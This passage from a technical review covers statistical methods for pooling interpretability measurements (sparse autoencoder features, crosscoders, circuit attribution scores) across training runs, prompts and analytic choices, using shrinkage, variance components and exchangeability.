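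Suvorikova and colleagues allow for splits by using optimal transport, which can divide each feature's share of the total activity among several partners. It chooses the division that best matches features that are usually active together overall. In one pair of SAEs, 99% of a feature for words like "mom" and "dad" went to a single partner, but this accounted for only 55% of the partner's activity, and the rest matched other features.

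Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures in Li's experiments, though. Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. In the setting where 304 of 2,560 pairs had passed, this raised the number only to 345.

### Pooling subspaces instead of directions

Features without a match may still lie in a subspace of activation space that every SAE's features span. Suppose one SAE has four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space, and another has features along (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same space.

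Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in varied directions, and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs found the eighty almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. But the planes that different SAEs found were much more alike than expected by chance.

In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features accounted for other SAEs' unstable features nearly as well as those SAEs' own main directions did. But these directions span a large space, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. Even a random 480-dimensional subspace would capture about 62% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap is inevitable.

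To pool subspaces, a researcher can describe each one by its projection matrix. If the columns of $V_s$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace from SAE $s$, then

$$P_s=V_sV_s^\top,\qquad \bar P=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}P_s.$$

$P_s$ doesn't depend on which vectors span the subspace, so the researcher doesn't need to match features. The leading eigenvectors of $\bar P$ span the directions that most of the SAEs share. The researcher can then remove all activity in this shared subspace and measure the effect on the output. This gives one score for the whole group of features and doesn't show what each one contributes.

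Shrinkage can also pull a single direction towards a subspace. Seong, Hong and Jung (2026), in *Augmented James-Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions*, develop a method for principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the simplest case, their estimate mixes the measured direction $\hat u$ with its projection onto a target subspace:

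$$\tilde u\propto t\,P\hat u+(1-t)\,\hat u,\qquad t=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2a}.$$

Here $P$ projects onto the target, $\rho^2$ is the squared cosine between the measured and true directions, and $a$ is the share of the true direction's squared length that lies in the target. If $\rho^2=0.25$ and $a=0.5$, shrinkage raises the squared cosine with the true direction from 0.25 to 0.57. If the target contains no information ($a=0$), the estimate approaches the ordinary one in large samples, so a poor target does little harm.

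For an SAE feature, the target could be the shared subspace from other SAEs. But Seong and colleagues estimate $\rho$ with formulas specific to principal components, so a researcher would have to choose the amount of shrinkage for SAEs by testing it on new data.

### Features in different networks

SAEs trained on different runs of a network are harder to match because training doesn't align the axes of the runs' activation spaces. Both runs may have a feature for French, but the cosine between the two directions doesn't measure how similar the features are. The spaces may also have different numbers of dimensions if the networks differ in size.

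One solution is to match features by when they are active. The researcher gives both networks the same text and pairs the features whose activations correlate most strongly. This doesn't require aligning the spaces, but separately trained SAEs may have learned different features.

Another approach aligns the networks first. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four language models into a shared space and trains a single SAE there. When two models received the same input, about 24 of the 32 active features were the same. The overlap was similar for a fifth model that wasn't used to train the SAE.

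A joint dictionary combines alignment and feature learning. The best-known kind is the crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several networks or checkpoints but gives each feature a separate direction in each of them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, write it as

$$f=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c x_c+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat x_c=W_{\text{dec}}^c f+b_{\text{dec}}^c,$$

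where $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ and $\hat x_c$ is its reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. All checkpoints share the feature activations $f$, so feature 17 is the same feature everywhere by construction.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three language models, including Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose the correct verb form at each checkpoint. A feature for the word "woman" had 55% of its total effect at the first checkpoint, 10% at the second and 34% at the third. A feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", had 82% of its effect at the last checkpoint. In general, features for grammatical categories replaced features for particular words as training progressed.

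Percentages like these are poor inputs for pooling because they ignore the effect's sign and overall size. A feature with no effect at one checkpoint will still get a positive percentage because of noise. The separate signed effects, each with a standard error, are better inputs. The crosscoders also worked less well when checkpoints were far apart, leaving more features that were never active.

Crosscoders can make networks look more similar or more different than they are. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation in every network, so it can't represent differences in when the feature is active, and the networks look too similar. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) calls this tendency to favour shared features a "shared prior". Training also penalises long directions, which can shrink a weak direction in one network to zero and make the networks look too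 different. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) finds that this penalty hides some shared features in the base model, so they appear to be chat-specific.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested how much a joint dictionary helps by training one on four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. When each model chose its active features independently, a typical feature's activations had a correlation of 0.79 between models, 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched after training. Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards each model's features for reconstructing the other models' activations.

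Attribution scores, which measure how strongly each feature influences the output, agreed less closely between models than the features' activity did, with an average correlation of only 0.48. With joint dictionaries, descriptions of features are therefore easier to pool than attribution scores. This evidence comes from different model families, and runs that differ only in their seed may agree more closely.

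### How matching errors affect a pooled score

Matching errors bias both the mean and the shrinkage weight. Return to the six training runs with a mean score of 0.40, a between-run variance of 0.0175 and a noise variance of 0.0225. Suppose the researcher wrongly matches the feature in one run out of six, on average, and that the wrong features have a true score of zero. The expected mean falls to 0.33. The between-run variance rises to

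$$\tfrac56(0.0175)+\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16\,(0.40)^2=0.037,$$

and the shrinkage weight rises from 0.44 to 0.62. The runs appear to differ more than they do, so the model pools too little.

A stricter similarity threshold reduces these errors but drops more features, which can have the opposite effect. If the feature is hard to detect in the run that scored 0.10, the researcher may find no match there and leave the run out. The other five scores have a mean of 0.46 and a sample variance of 0.023, almost exactly the noise variance. The weight then falls to 0.02, and the model estimates that the remaining runs barely differ.

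Counting the missing score as zero gives a mean of 0.38, which is closer to 0.40 but still wrong, because the network may have the feature even if the SAE didn't find it. A better model separately estimates the probability that a run has the feature and the distribution of scores among runs that do. Searching for matches on one set of prompts and measuring scores on another also avoids favouring pairs that agree by chance.

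Training several SAEs per run helps distinguish features the network lacks from features an SAE failed to find. Suppose five runs in six have a feature, and an SAE finds it 60% of the time when it is there. If one SAE doesn't find it, there is still a 67% chance that the network has it. If three independently trained SAEs all miss it, the chance falls to 24%.

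## Separating variation between runs, prompts and methods

After matching a feature across runs, a researcher still has to estimate the between-run and within-run variances. This requires a table of scores, with a row for each run and a column for each prompt, because a single score per run isn't enough to tell the two variances apart.

### The parts of a score

Let $y_{jpk}$ be the $k$th measurement of the feature's score in run $j$ on prompt $p$. A simple model splits it into

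$$y_{jpk}=\mu+u_j+v_p+(uv)_{jp}+e_{jpk}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all runs and prompts, $u_j$ is run $j$'s deviation from that mean, and $v_p$ is prompt $p$'s deviation from it. The run-by-prompt effect $(uv)_{jp}$ covers prompts that affect one run more than others, and $e_{jpk}$ is residual noise. If the overall mean is 0.40, run 3 averages 0.45 and prompt 7 averages 0.50, the first three terms predict 0.55 for run 3 on prompt 7. If the measured score is 0.62, the remaining 0.07 is the run-by-prompt effect plus the residual.

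With one measurement per run and prompt, those two parts stay combined as "the rest", and only repeated measurements can separate them. An exact repeat would give the same number, so a useful repeat has to change something, such as the corrupted prompt that supplies the replacement activation.

The table of scores provides estimates of all three variances. Subtracting the run and prompt effects from each score leaves a residual with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$. With $m$ prompts, the run averages have an expected variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/m$, so subtracting $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}/m$ from their observed variance gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$. The same calculation on the prompt averages gives $\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}$. When some scores are missing, statisticians usually use restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which generalises this calculation.

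The three variances then show how precise a new study would be. With $n$ runs and $m$ prompts, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nm}.$$

The table shows this formula's results for three designs with 1,000 scores each, using invented variances of 0.02 for runs, 0.04 for prompts and 0.30 for all other sources.

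| Runs | Prompts | Variance from runs | From prompts | From the rest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.046 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 | 0.0003 | 0.067 |

The rest is by far the largest source of variation in a single score, but it adds little to the standard error of the average because its contribution shrinks as the total number of scores grows. With five runs, using ten times as many prompts would lower the standard error only from 0.067 to 0.064. An analyst who treated the 1,000 scores as independent would report a standard error of 0.019 for all three designs.

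Adding prompts takes much less compute than adding training runs, so many researchers will have to accept the first design. They can still make a more precise claim if they limit it to the five networks they have, because the standard error then excludes the variance between runs and falls to 0.022.

### Prompts as random effects

In a crossed design every run receives the same prompts, while in a nested design each run receives its own. Crossing makes runs easier to compare, because a prompt that produces high scores in every run raises all the run averages equally. For the same reason, comparing the run averages doesn't show how much the result depends on the choice of prompts.

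In the design with 100 runs and 10 prompts, the run averages have a variance of 0.02 + 0.30/10 = 0.05, so the two-pass analysis from fMRI gives a standard error of 0.022 for the overall mean. This is too small if the claim is about prompts of this type in general, for which the true standard error is 0.067. The analysis misses the variation between prompts because every run uses the same ten. If each run instead received ten new prompts, that variation would show up in the run averages, and the true standard error would be only 0.023.

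fMRI researchers make the same mistake with stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, surveyed 100 experiments and found that 63 used a sample of stimuli to support a claim about a wider population of them. They knew of no earlier fMRI study that had treated both people and stimuli as crossed random effects, meaning as samples from populations.

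A reanalysis used scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded more strongly to faces than to shapes by 26 standard errors. When the stimuli were modelled as random effects, the difference was 2.8 standard errors. The difference between angry and fearful faces fell from 3.3 standard errors to 0.7. The estimated responses barely changed, but became much less certain.

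The correction was larger when there were fewer stimuli. In another experiment, participants answered arithmetic problems from a pool of more than 7,000, and almost everyone heard the same six stories. Modelling the stimuli as random lowered the average test statistic by 4% for arithmetic and by 45% for stories.

Some stimuli should remain fixed effects. Westfall and colleagues give the example of a study of single-digit numbers that tests all of them, so there is no wider population to sample. An interpretability researcher could likewise test every two-digit year in a single sentence. But a claim about how the network compares years in ordinary text would still depend on the choice of sentence.

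Using the same prompts in every run also affects the shrinkage weight. Suppose there are ten shared prompts, and the scores have a variance of 0.02 from runs, 0.20 from prompts and 0.14 from residual variation. Within one run, the scores have a variance of 0.34, so the usual squared standard error of the run's average is 0.034. The expected variance between run averages is also 0.034, with 0.02 from real differences between runs and 0.014 from residual variation. Subtracting the squared standard error gives a between-run variance of zero, so the model pools the runs completely despite their real differences.

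That result is wrong because the prompt effects are the same for every run, so they can't make the runs' averages differ. The relevant noise is 0.014, which gives a weight of 0.59. A researcher with a crossed design should therefore remove the prompt averages before estimating the within-run variance.

Prompts may also resemble each other too closely to count as independent. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) groups benchmark prompts with similar meanings and gives each group a single success rate. On tests of resistance to attacks, treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The paper's model reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%.

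This problem is likely in interpretability work because prompts often come from templates. If 200 prompts are really 40 templates with five nearly identical versions each, the variance from prompts in the first design is closer to 0.04/40 than to 0.04/200. Llewellyn and colleagues also weight every group equally, however many prompts it contains. This changes the estimand from the average over prompts to the average over topics, so researchers should choose between the two deliberately.

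### Variance components in benchmark scores

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) is the closest counterpart in research on AI behaviour to a table of runs and prompts. It trained small game-playing agents with and without memory, using 30 seeds for each type. Every agent played the same 64 maps, and three re-evaluations with new random action choices measured the noise.

For the final success rate, noise from a single evaluation made up 16% of the variance between seeds for the agents with memory and 37% for those without. Most of the difference between seeds was therefore real, and more evaluations would have added little. Success varied more between maps. For the agents without memory, the variance between maps was 0.0911, so a 95% interval for success on new maps would extend at least 7.4 percentage points either way, even with unlimited seeds.

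Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts made them much noisier. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each run had "acquired" the task, meaning its success rate passed a threshold at two checkpoints in a row. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this verdict. Detecting a ten-point difference between the two types of agent would take 11 seeds with success rates but 93 with verdicts. A circuit is also a set of yes-or-no verdicts, since each component is either in it or not.

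*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same approach to language model benchmarks. Test items and prompt wordings are random effects, while the model is a fixed effect because researchers usually choose models on purpose and don't want to generalise to a population of them. In a safety benchmark where three AI judges rated the answers, differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the overall score, differences in how judges rated particular items for another 17%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

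Adding test items does not reduce the variance from judges. Messing found that standard errors that left out such sources of variance were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included them. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a result that still depended on the judge.

Attribution scores have a further source of apparent variation between runs that benchmark scores lack: errors in matching features.

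### How noisy attribution scores are

Méloux and colleagues measured variation across prompts in the most detail. For every prompt, they calculated the exact causal effect of each connection, or edge, between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation over prompts was often close to half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

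These figures describe single prompts, and averages are much more precise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, and if it is twice the mean, the standard error is 20%. The exact scores of important edges should therefore be fairly stable in a dataset of ordinary size.

The selected circuits were much less stable. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each a random sample with replacement from the original prompts, and found a new circuit for each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56.

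Choosing edges by a cutoff can turn small errors in scores into large differences between circuits. Suppose a circuit includes every edge that scores above 0.100, and each score has a standard error of 0.005. An edge with a true score of 0.120 almost always passes, but one with a true score of 0.101 passes only 58% of the time. If ten edges always pass and twenty pass half the time, two circuits will typically share 15 of the 25 edges found in either one, an overlap of 0.60. An overlap of 0.56 is therefore consistent with a stable core and many borderline edges.

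The bootstrap may also exaggerate the problem. It is meant to imitate collecting new prompts, but when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets of the same kind, the average overlap was 0.79. Paraphrased prompts gave an average of 0.80, although that leaves out one of the three tasks.

The proposal to replace the plain average over prompts with a shrinkage estimator would help only in some cases. If all edges have the same standard error, shrinking their scores towards a common mean keeps them in the same order, so a circuit of the 20 highest-scoring edges would not change. Shrinkage can change the order if some scores are noisier than others, or if the researcher matches edges across runs and shrinks each edge's score towards that edge's own average over runs.

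No published study appears to have tried to separate variation between runs, prompts and methods in attribution scores from several training runs. Trott comes close by fitting a single curve to the strongest previous-token head in all 36 Pythia runs. The curve explained 95% of the variance, most of it due to changes over training. Using the same curve for every run is complete pooling, which leaves out systematic differences between model sizes. In larger models, attention to the previous token emerged earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

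Shrinkage has had mixed results in neighbouring fields. A reward model predicts how people will rate AI answers, and *PEBS* (2026) uses shrinkage to adjust such a model to individual raters. On one dataset, shrinking both the level and the slope of each rater's adjustment reduced the error by almost 10%, but shrinking only one increased it. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), James–Stein shrinkage of forecasts within groups of related questions did not meaningfully change accuracy.

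Voting is an alternative to shrinkage for stabilising circuits. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete random prompts, find a circuit from the rest and count how often each component appears. They keep components that appear almost every time, exclude those that almost never do, and leave the others undecided. They also prove how many changes to the dataset the decisions can withstand. If each prompt has a 90% chance of deletion and a decision requires 95% agreement, the guarantee covers any five additions, deletions or replacements.

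In language models, this method's circuits matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary circuits while using up to 80% fewer edges. The method suits borderline edges because it doesn't force a decision on them. But the guarantee applies only to one network, and even a stable edge there may have no counterpart in another run.

### Choosing what counts as noise

The shrinkage weight also depends on which parts of the measurement the researcher repeats. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) examined scores for how well a language model can describe SAE features. One model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, and a second uses that description to predict the feature's activity. The team calculated each score's reliability with the intraclass correlation, which has the same formula as the shrinkage weight for a feature scored once.

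The reliability of one widely used score on Pythia 160M was 0.86 when only the wording of the descriptions changed, but about zero with a new random sample of texts. A researcher who estimated the noise from rewording alone would hardly shrink the scores, even though the differences between features would mostly disappear with new texts. A model that included the sampling of texts would give every feature nearly the same score.

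The SAE's own seed adds more variation within each run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that averaging over several SAEs can make results more robust but takes more compute.

### Errors that all runs share

Pooling can't remove an error that is the same in every run, such as one caused by the linear approximation in edge attribution patching. Suppose an output probability depends on a head's activation $a$ through the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-a})$, with $a=2$ on the clean prompt and $a=0$ on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50, so the exact score is −0.38. Edge attribution patching multiplies the slope at the clean prompt, 0.105, by the change in activation, −2, and gives −0.21.

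The curve is nearly flat when the network is confident, and every well-trained run may be confident on this task. The average over runs would then also be about −0.21, however many runs there are. A researcher can estimate the bias by calculating exact scores for a small sample of prompts in each run.

Comparing several methods on the same network can also reveal such errors. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examines methods that score the words in a model's input, using ten fine-tuned models with different seeds. The methods gave different scores even for the same model and seed, so at least some of them must add bias. Agreement between methods would be weaker evidence that they are unbiased, since two methods can share a flaw.

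*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail. Pooling across runs directly addresses only estimation error.

| Failure | Example | Effect of pooling runs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A score is noisy because there are few prompts | Reduces the error |
| Misspecification | No circuit of the allowed kind reproduces the behaviour well | Doesn't help |
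| Non-identifiability | Several different circuits reproduce it equally well | Doesn't help |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Activations contain information that the network doesn't use | Doesn't help |

A result can repeat across seeds even when the measurement doesn't support the claim. One paper tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. It trained probes for sentiment on BERT, a language model, and on 100 copies with random weights. The probes on the trained network were far more accurate than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly more accurate than the probes on the random networks at any layer. Pooling probe accuracies over ten trained networks would give a precise estimate well above chance, but it would not show whether training had contributed to that accuracy.

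The paper turns this comparison into a general test. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits the trained network and $T_b$ is the same measure for the $b$th of $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed. The probes also worked on random networks because each layer's input already contains much information about the words, and some of it survives random processing.

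The natural quantity to pool across training runs is the difference between each trained network and the same network at its starting weights. Reveron-Fonseca made this comparison in 20 runs of the agents with memory. A probe predicted the number of elapsed steps from an agent's memory with an average $R^2$ of 0.52 before training and 0.84 after. $R^2$ rose in 19 of the 20 runs, which is much better evidence of learning than the 0.84 alone.

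### When several circuits fit

Non-identifiability means that the available measurements can't single out one explanation, even with unlimited data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input $X$ of 0 or 1 and two components that both copy it, $A=X$ and $B=X$. The output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does one with only $B$. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which to choose, because the two are the same size.

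Attribution scores can be even more misleading when two components, $A$ and $B$, back each other up. If a researcher sets $A$ to 0, $B$ still produces the correct output, so $A$ has a score of exactly zero, and the same is true of $B$ when $A$ is intact. If every training run learns the same pair, all the scores will be zero, with no variation between runs or prompts. A researcher who fits a shrinkage model to these scores would conclude with great confidence that neither component matters.

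Different interventions can distinguish these circuits. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which a circuit containing only $B$ can't explain. The same test on $B$ rules out the circuit containing only $A$, so only the circuit with both components explains all the results. In a large network, though, researchers rarely know in advance which combinations of components to test.

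Unstable circuits may be a sign of non-identifiability, but they don't prove it. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several peaks in the distribution of overlaps between circuits. Several distinct circuits that fit equally well could produce this pattern, but so could a few borderline edges. More prompts would help distinguish these explanations, because they make borderline edges more stable but don't favor one equally good circuit over another.

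### Can analytic choices be random effects?

To find a circuit, a researcher has to choose how to replace activations, how to average the scores and where to set the threshold, among other things. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of such choices on the task of naming a later year, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They took the most typical of the seven circuits as the reference, which had 28 edges. One of the others had 10 edges and shared only three with the reference, an overlap of 0.09. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size, which limited it to at most 0.36.

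Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger comparison on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name. Mahale crossed options from published software for seven analytic choices, giving 15,840 combinations. A fixed program then summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

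Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of them chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Much of the disagreement was about circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about the layers alone differed 27% of the time. All of this variation occurred within one trained network. The study's "seed" only selected prompts, and changing it had almost no effect.

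The method should not be modelled as a random effect and averaged over, because Westfall and colleagues' definition of a random effect requires that other options could have served the researcher's purpose equally well. Researchers learn something different about a component depending on whether they replace its activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another prompt. A new sample of corrupted prompts or a paraphrase usually does meet the definition.

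Mahale treats the combinations of method choices as a designed grid and calculates no p-values across them. The reported intervals apply only to that grid. Modeling the combinations as a random effect would require a population of methods, and the variance would depend on which methods developers included in the software. Estimating one variance per choice would also miss interactions between choices. In a REML analysis of circuit size, 79% of the variance came from the combination of how activations were replaced and how prompts were corrupted.

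Averaging can also produce a conclusion that few of the analyses support. Across Mahale's combinations, 48% of the statements placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late layers. Averaging the layer positions would put the behaviour near the middle of the network, where only 8.5% of the statements placed it. Researchers who pool runs should therefore use the same method for every run, then repeat the whole analysis with each reasonable alternative and report the results separately.

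## Which runs are exchangeable

A shrinkage model treats the runs as draws from one population when it separates the variance between runs from the noise. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the researcher knows about the runs. It is easier to justify for ten runs that differ only in their seed than for ten checkpoints of one run or ten models downloaded from the internet, although the shrinkage estimate can be computed in all three cases.

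### What exchangeability means

Quantities are exchangeable if their labels are uninformative, as Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, puts it. Formally, their joint probability distribution has to stay the same for every reordering $\pi$ of the labels:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{\pi(1)},\dots,x_{\pi(n)}).$$

Bernardo's example is a drug trial. If patients receive different doses, a researcher will expect some to respond more strongly than others, so the patients' labels matter. But the researcher may have no such expectation about patients of the same sex and ethnic group who receive the same dose. This is conditional exchangeability, which means that the labels are uninformative once the researcher accounts for the known differences. In a shrinkage model, exchangeability applies to the runs' true scores, so runs with different standard errors can still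 be exchangeable.

De Finetti's theorem connects this judgement to the two-level model. If a person judges a sequence to be exchangeable however long it continues, their beliefs about it are the same as if someone had picked an unknown distribution and drawn every value from it independently. The two-level model also assumes that this distribution is normal, with an unknown mean $\mu$ and variance $t^2$, which the theorem doesn't imply.

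*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (Fortini and Petrone, 2024) gives the example of an urn with a fixed but unknown mix of coloured balls. Exchangeability describes what an observer knows about the draws, not how the urn got its contents, so nobody has to have actually picked a distribution.

Exchangeability also differs from independence. Fortini and Petrone point out that someone who treats observations as independent learns nothing about the next observation from the last. Such a person would have no reason to pool. Suppose a researcher expects a feature's mean score to be 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and expects true scores to vary around that mean with a variance of 0.0175. After learning that one run's true score is 0.60, the researcher would raise the expected score for the next run from 0.40 to 0.54. The runs would be independent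 only if the researcher already knew $\mu$ and $t^2$.

Exchangeable units don't have to be similar. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to Lindley and Smith's method, arguing that schools differ widely. Gelman replies in the blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) that Kempthorne had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". If schools differ a lot, the between-school variance is large and the model shrinks their estimates only a little. Known differences, such as those in schools' previous results, can enter the model as predictors.

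The same confusion appears in *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), which compares 29 versions of a neural-network weather model. It divides the standard deviation between versions by the standard deviation within them, and takes a ratio below 1 to imply that the versions are exchangeable. The ratio measures how similar the versions are, but the paper's statistical model makes them exchangeable whatever the ratio, because it draws every version's mean from the same normal distribution.

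Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) provide a common scale for the similarity of language models in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They estimated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models predict text, from the probabilities the models gave to 10,000 passages. The table compares their results with what exchangeability requires.

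| Networks compared | KL divergence, bits per byte | Exchangeable? | Model to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late checkpoints of one run, 1,000 steps apart | 0.01–0.05 | No, they have an order | Growth curve |
| Runs with different seeds | About 0.1 | Yes | Simple partial pooling |
| Models of different sizes | 0.15–1.7 | After adjusting for size | Regression on size |
| Fine-tuned variant and its parent | 0.40 (median) | No, they have a family tree | Tree-structured effects |

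The most similar networks in the table, neighbouring checkpoints, are not exchangeable.

### Runs that differ only in their seed

The strongest case for simple pooling is a set of runs that use the same training recipe and differ only in their random seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size and fifty in all. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. All the runs use the same code and settings. The seed determines the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches.

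Before measuring anything, a researcher has no reason to expect a higher score from seed 3 than from seed 7. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) make this idea explicit by assuming that an architecture and a training procedure define a probability distribution over networks, and treating each seed as a draw from it. This distribution is the population that $\mu$ and $t^2$ describe.

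In PolyPythias, runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of seed 0, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect the early peak arose because all the runs began by choosing the same wrong answers.

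They also trained probes on the runs' activations for seven language tasks, such as recognising parts of speech. Probe scores rose and levelled off at similar times in all five sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden jumps in training loss. These two runs are consistent with exchangeability, because nobody could have known in advance which seeds would fail, and they provide evidence about how runs are distributed in the population.

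Between-run variance can change during training. Fehlauer and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of five seeds at each model size. From about step 16 to step 256, the runs' predictions became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the runs moved apart while learning to use context, although every run's predictions kept improving. Runs of larger models then slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

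A shrinkage weight estimated at step 256 could therefore be much too low at step 2,000, if internal measurements follow the same pattern as predictions. The choice of prompts also matters, because runs agreed best on common words and function words such as "the", and their predictions of rare words differed more at the end of training than at the start.

### What counts as one recipe

Changing the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, can change which population a run belongs to. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models up to 50 times per design. For each attention head in one network, they used 100 prompts to find the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of every other network. A head's stability is its average similarity to these best matches.

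In an eight-layer design, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Part of this drop may come from the matching. Heads in a middle layer resemble each other less than heads in an early or late layer, so good matches are less likely to occur by chance.

Stability improved substantially when Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which also pulls the model's weights towards zero at every step. Runs with different optimisers may therefore have different between-run variances. Suppose a score has a between-run variance of 0.030 with Adam and 0.005 with AdamW, with the same mean and a noise variance of 0.0225 for both. The correct shrinkage weights are 0.57 for the Adam runs and 0.18 for the AdamW runs. A researcher who pooled equal numbers of both would give every run a weight of about 0.44.

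Items that share a label sometimes differ in a known way. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) describes a set of Canadian weather forecasts whose odd- and even-numbered members come from different weather models, and suggests splitting such a set into exchangeable parts.

PolyPythias may have a similar problem. According to *Pythia*, an unofficial guide to the checkpoints, the original 14M and 31M models (seed 0) were trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset, while seeds 1 to 9 were trained on the standard version. If so, seed 0 was not exchangeable with the others at those sizes, which would affect the agreement scores above because they compare every run with seed 0.

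EleutherAI, the organisation behind Pythia, has also released three 160M runs that differ from seed 0 only in data order and three that differ only in initial weights. Adding these six to the ten ordinary runs would not produce sixteen exchangeable runs, because each of the six shares either its initial weights or its data order with seed 0. They are more useful for estimating how much of the between-run variance comes from data order and how much from initial weights.

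### Checkpoints of one run

The order of checkpoints matters. If a head gives 5% of its attention to the previous token at step 100 and 80% at step 100,000, it has probably learned to track that token. If the step numbers were swapped, the head would have lost that ability, which is much less plausible.

Checkpoints also repeat much of the same information. Suppose a score has variance $\sigma^2$ across runs at each of $n$ checkpoints, and any two checkpoints of the same run have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of one run's average over its checkpoints is then

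$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

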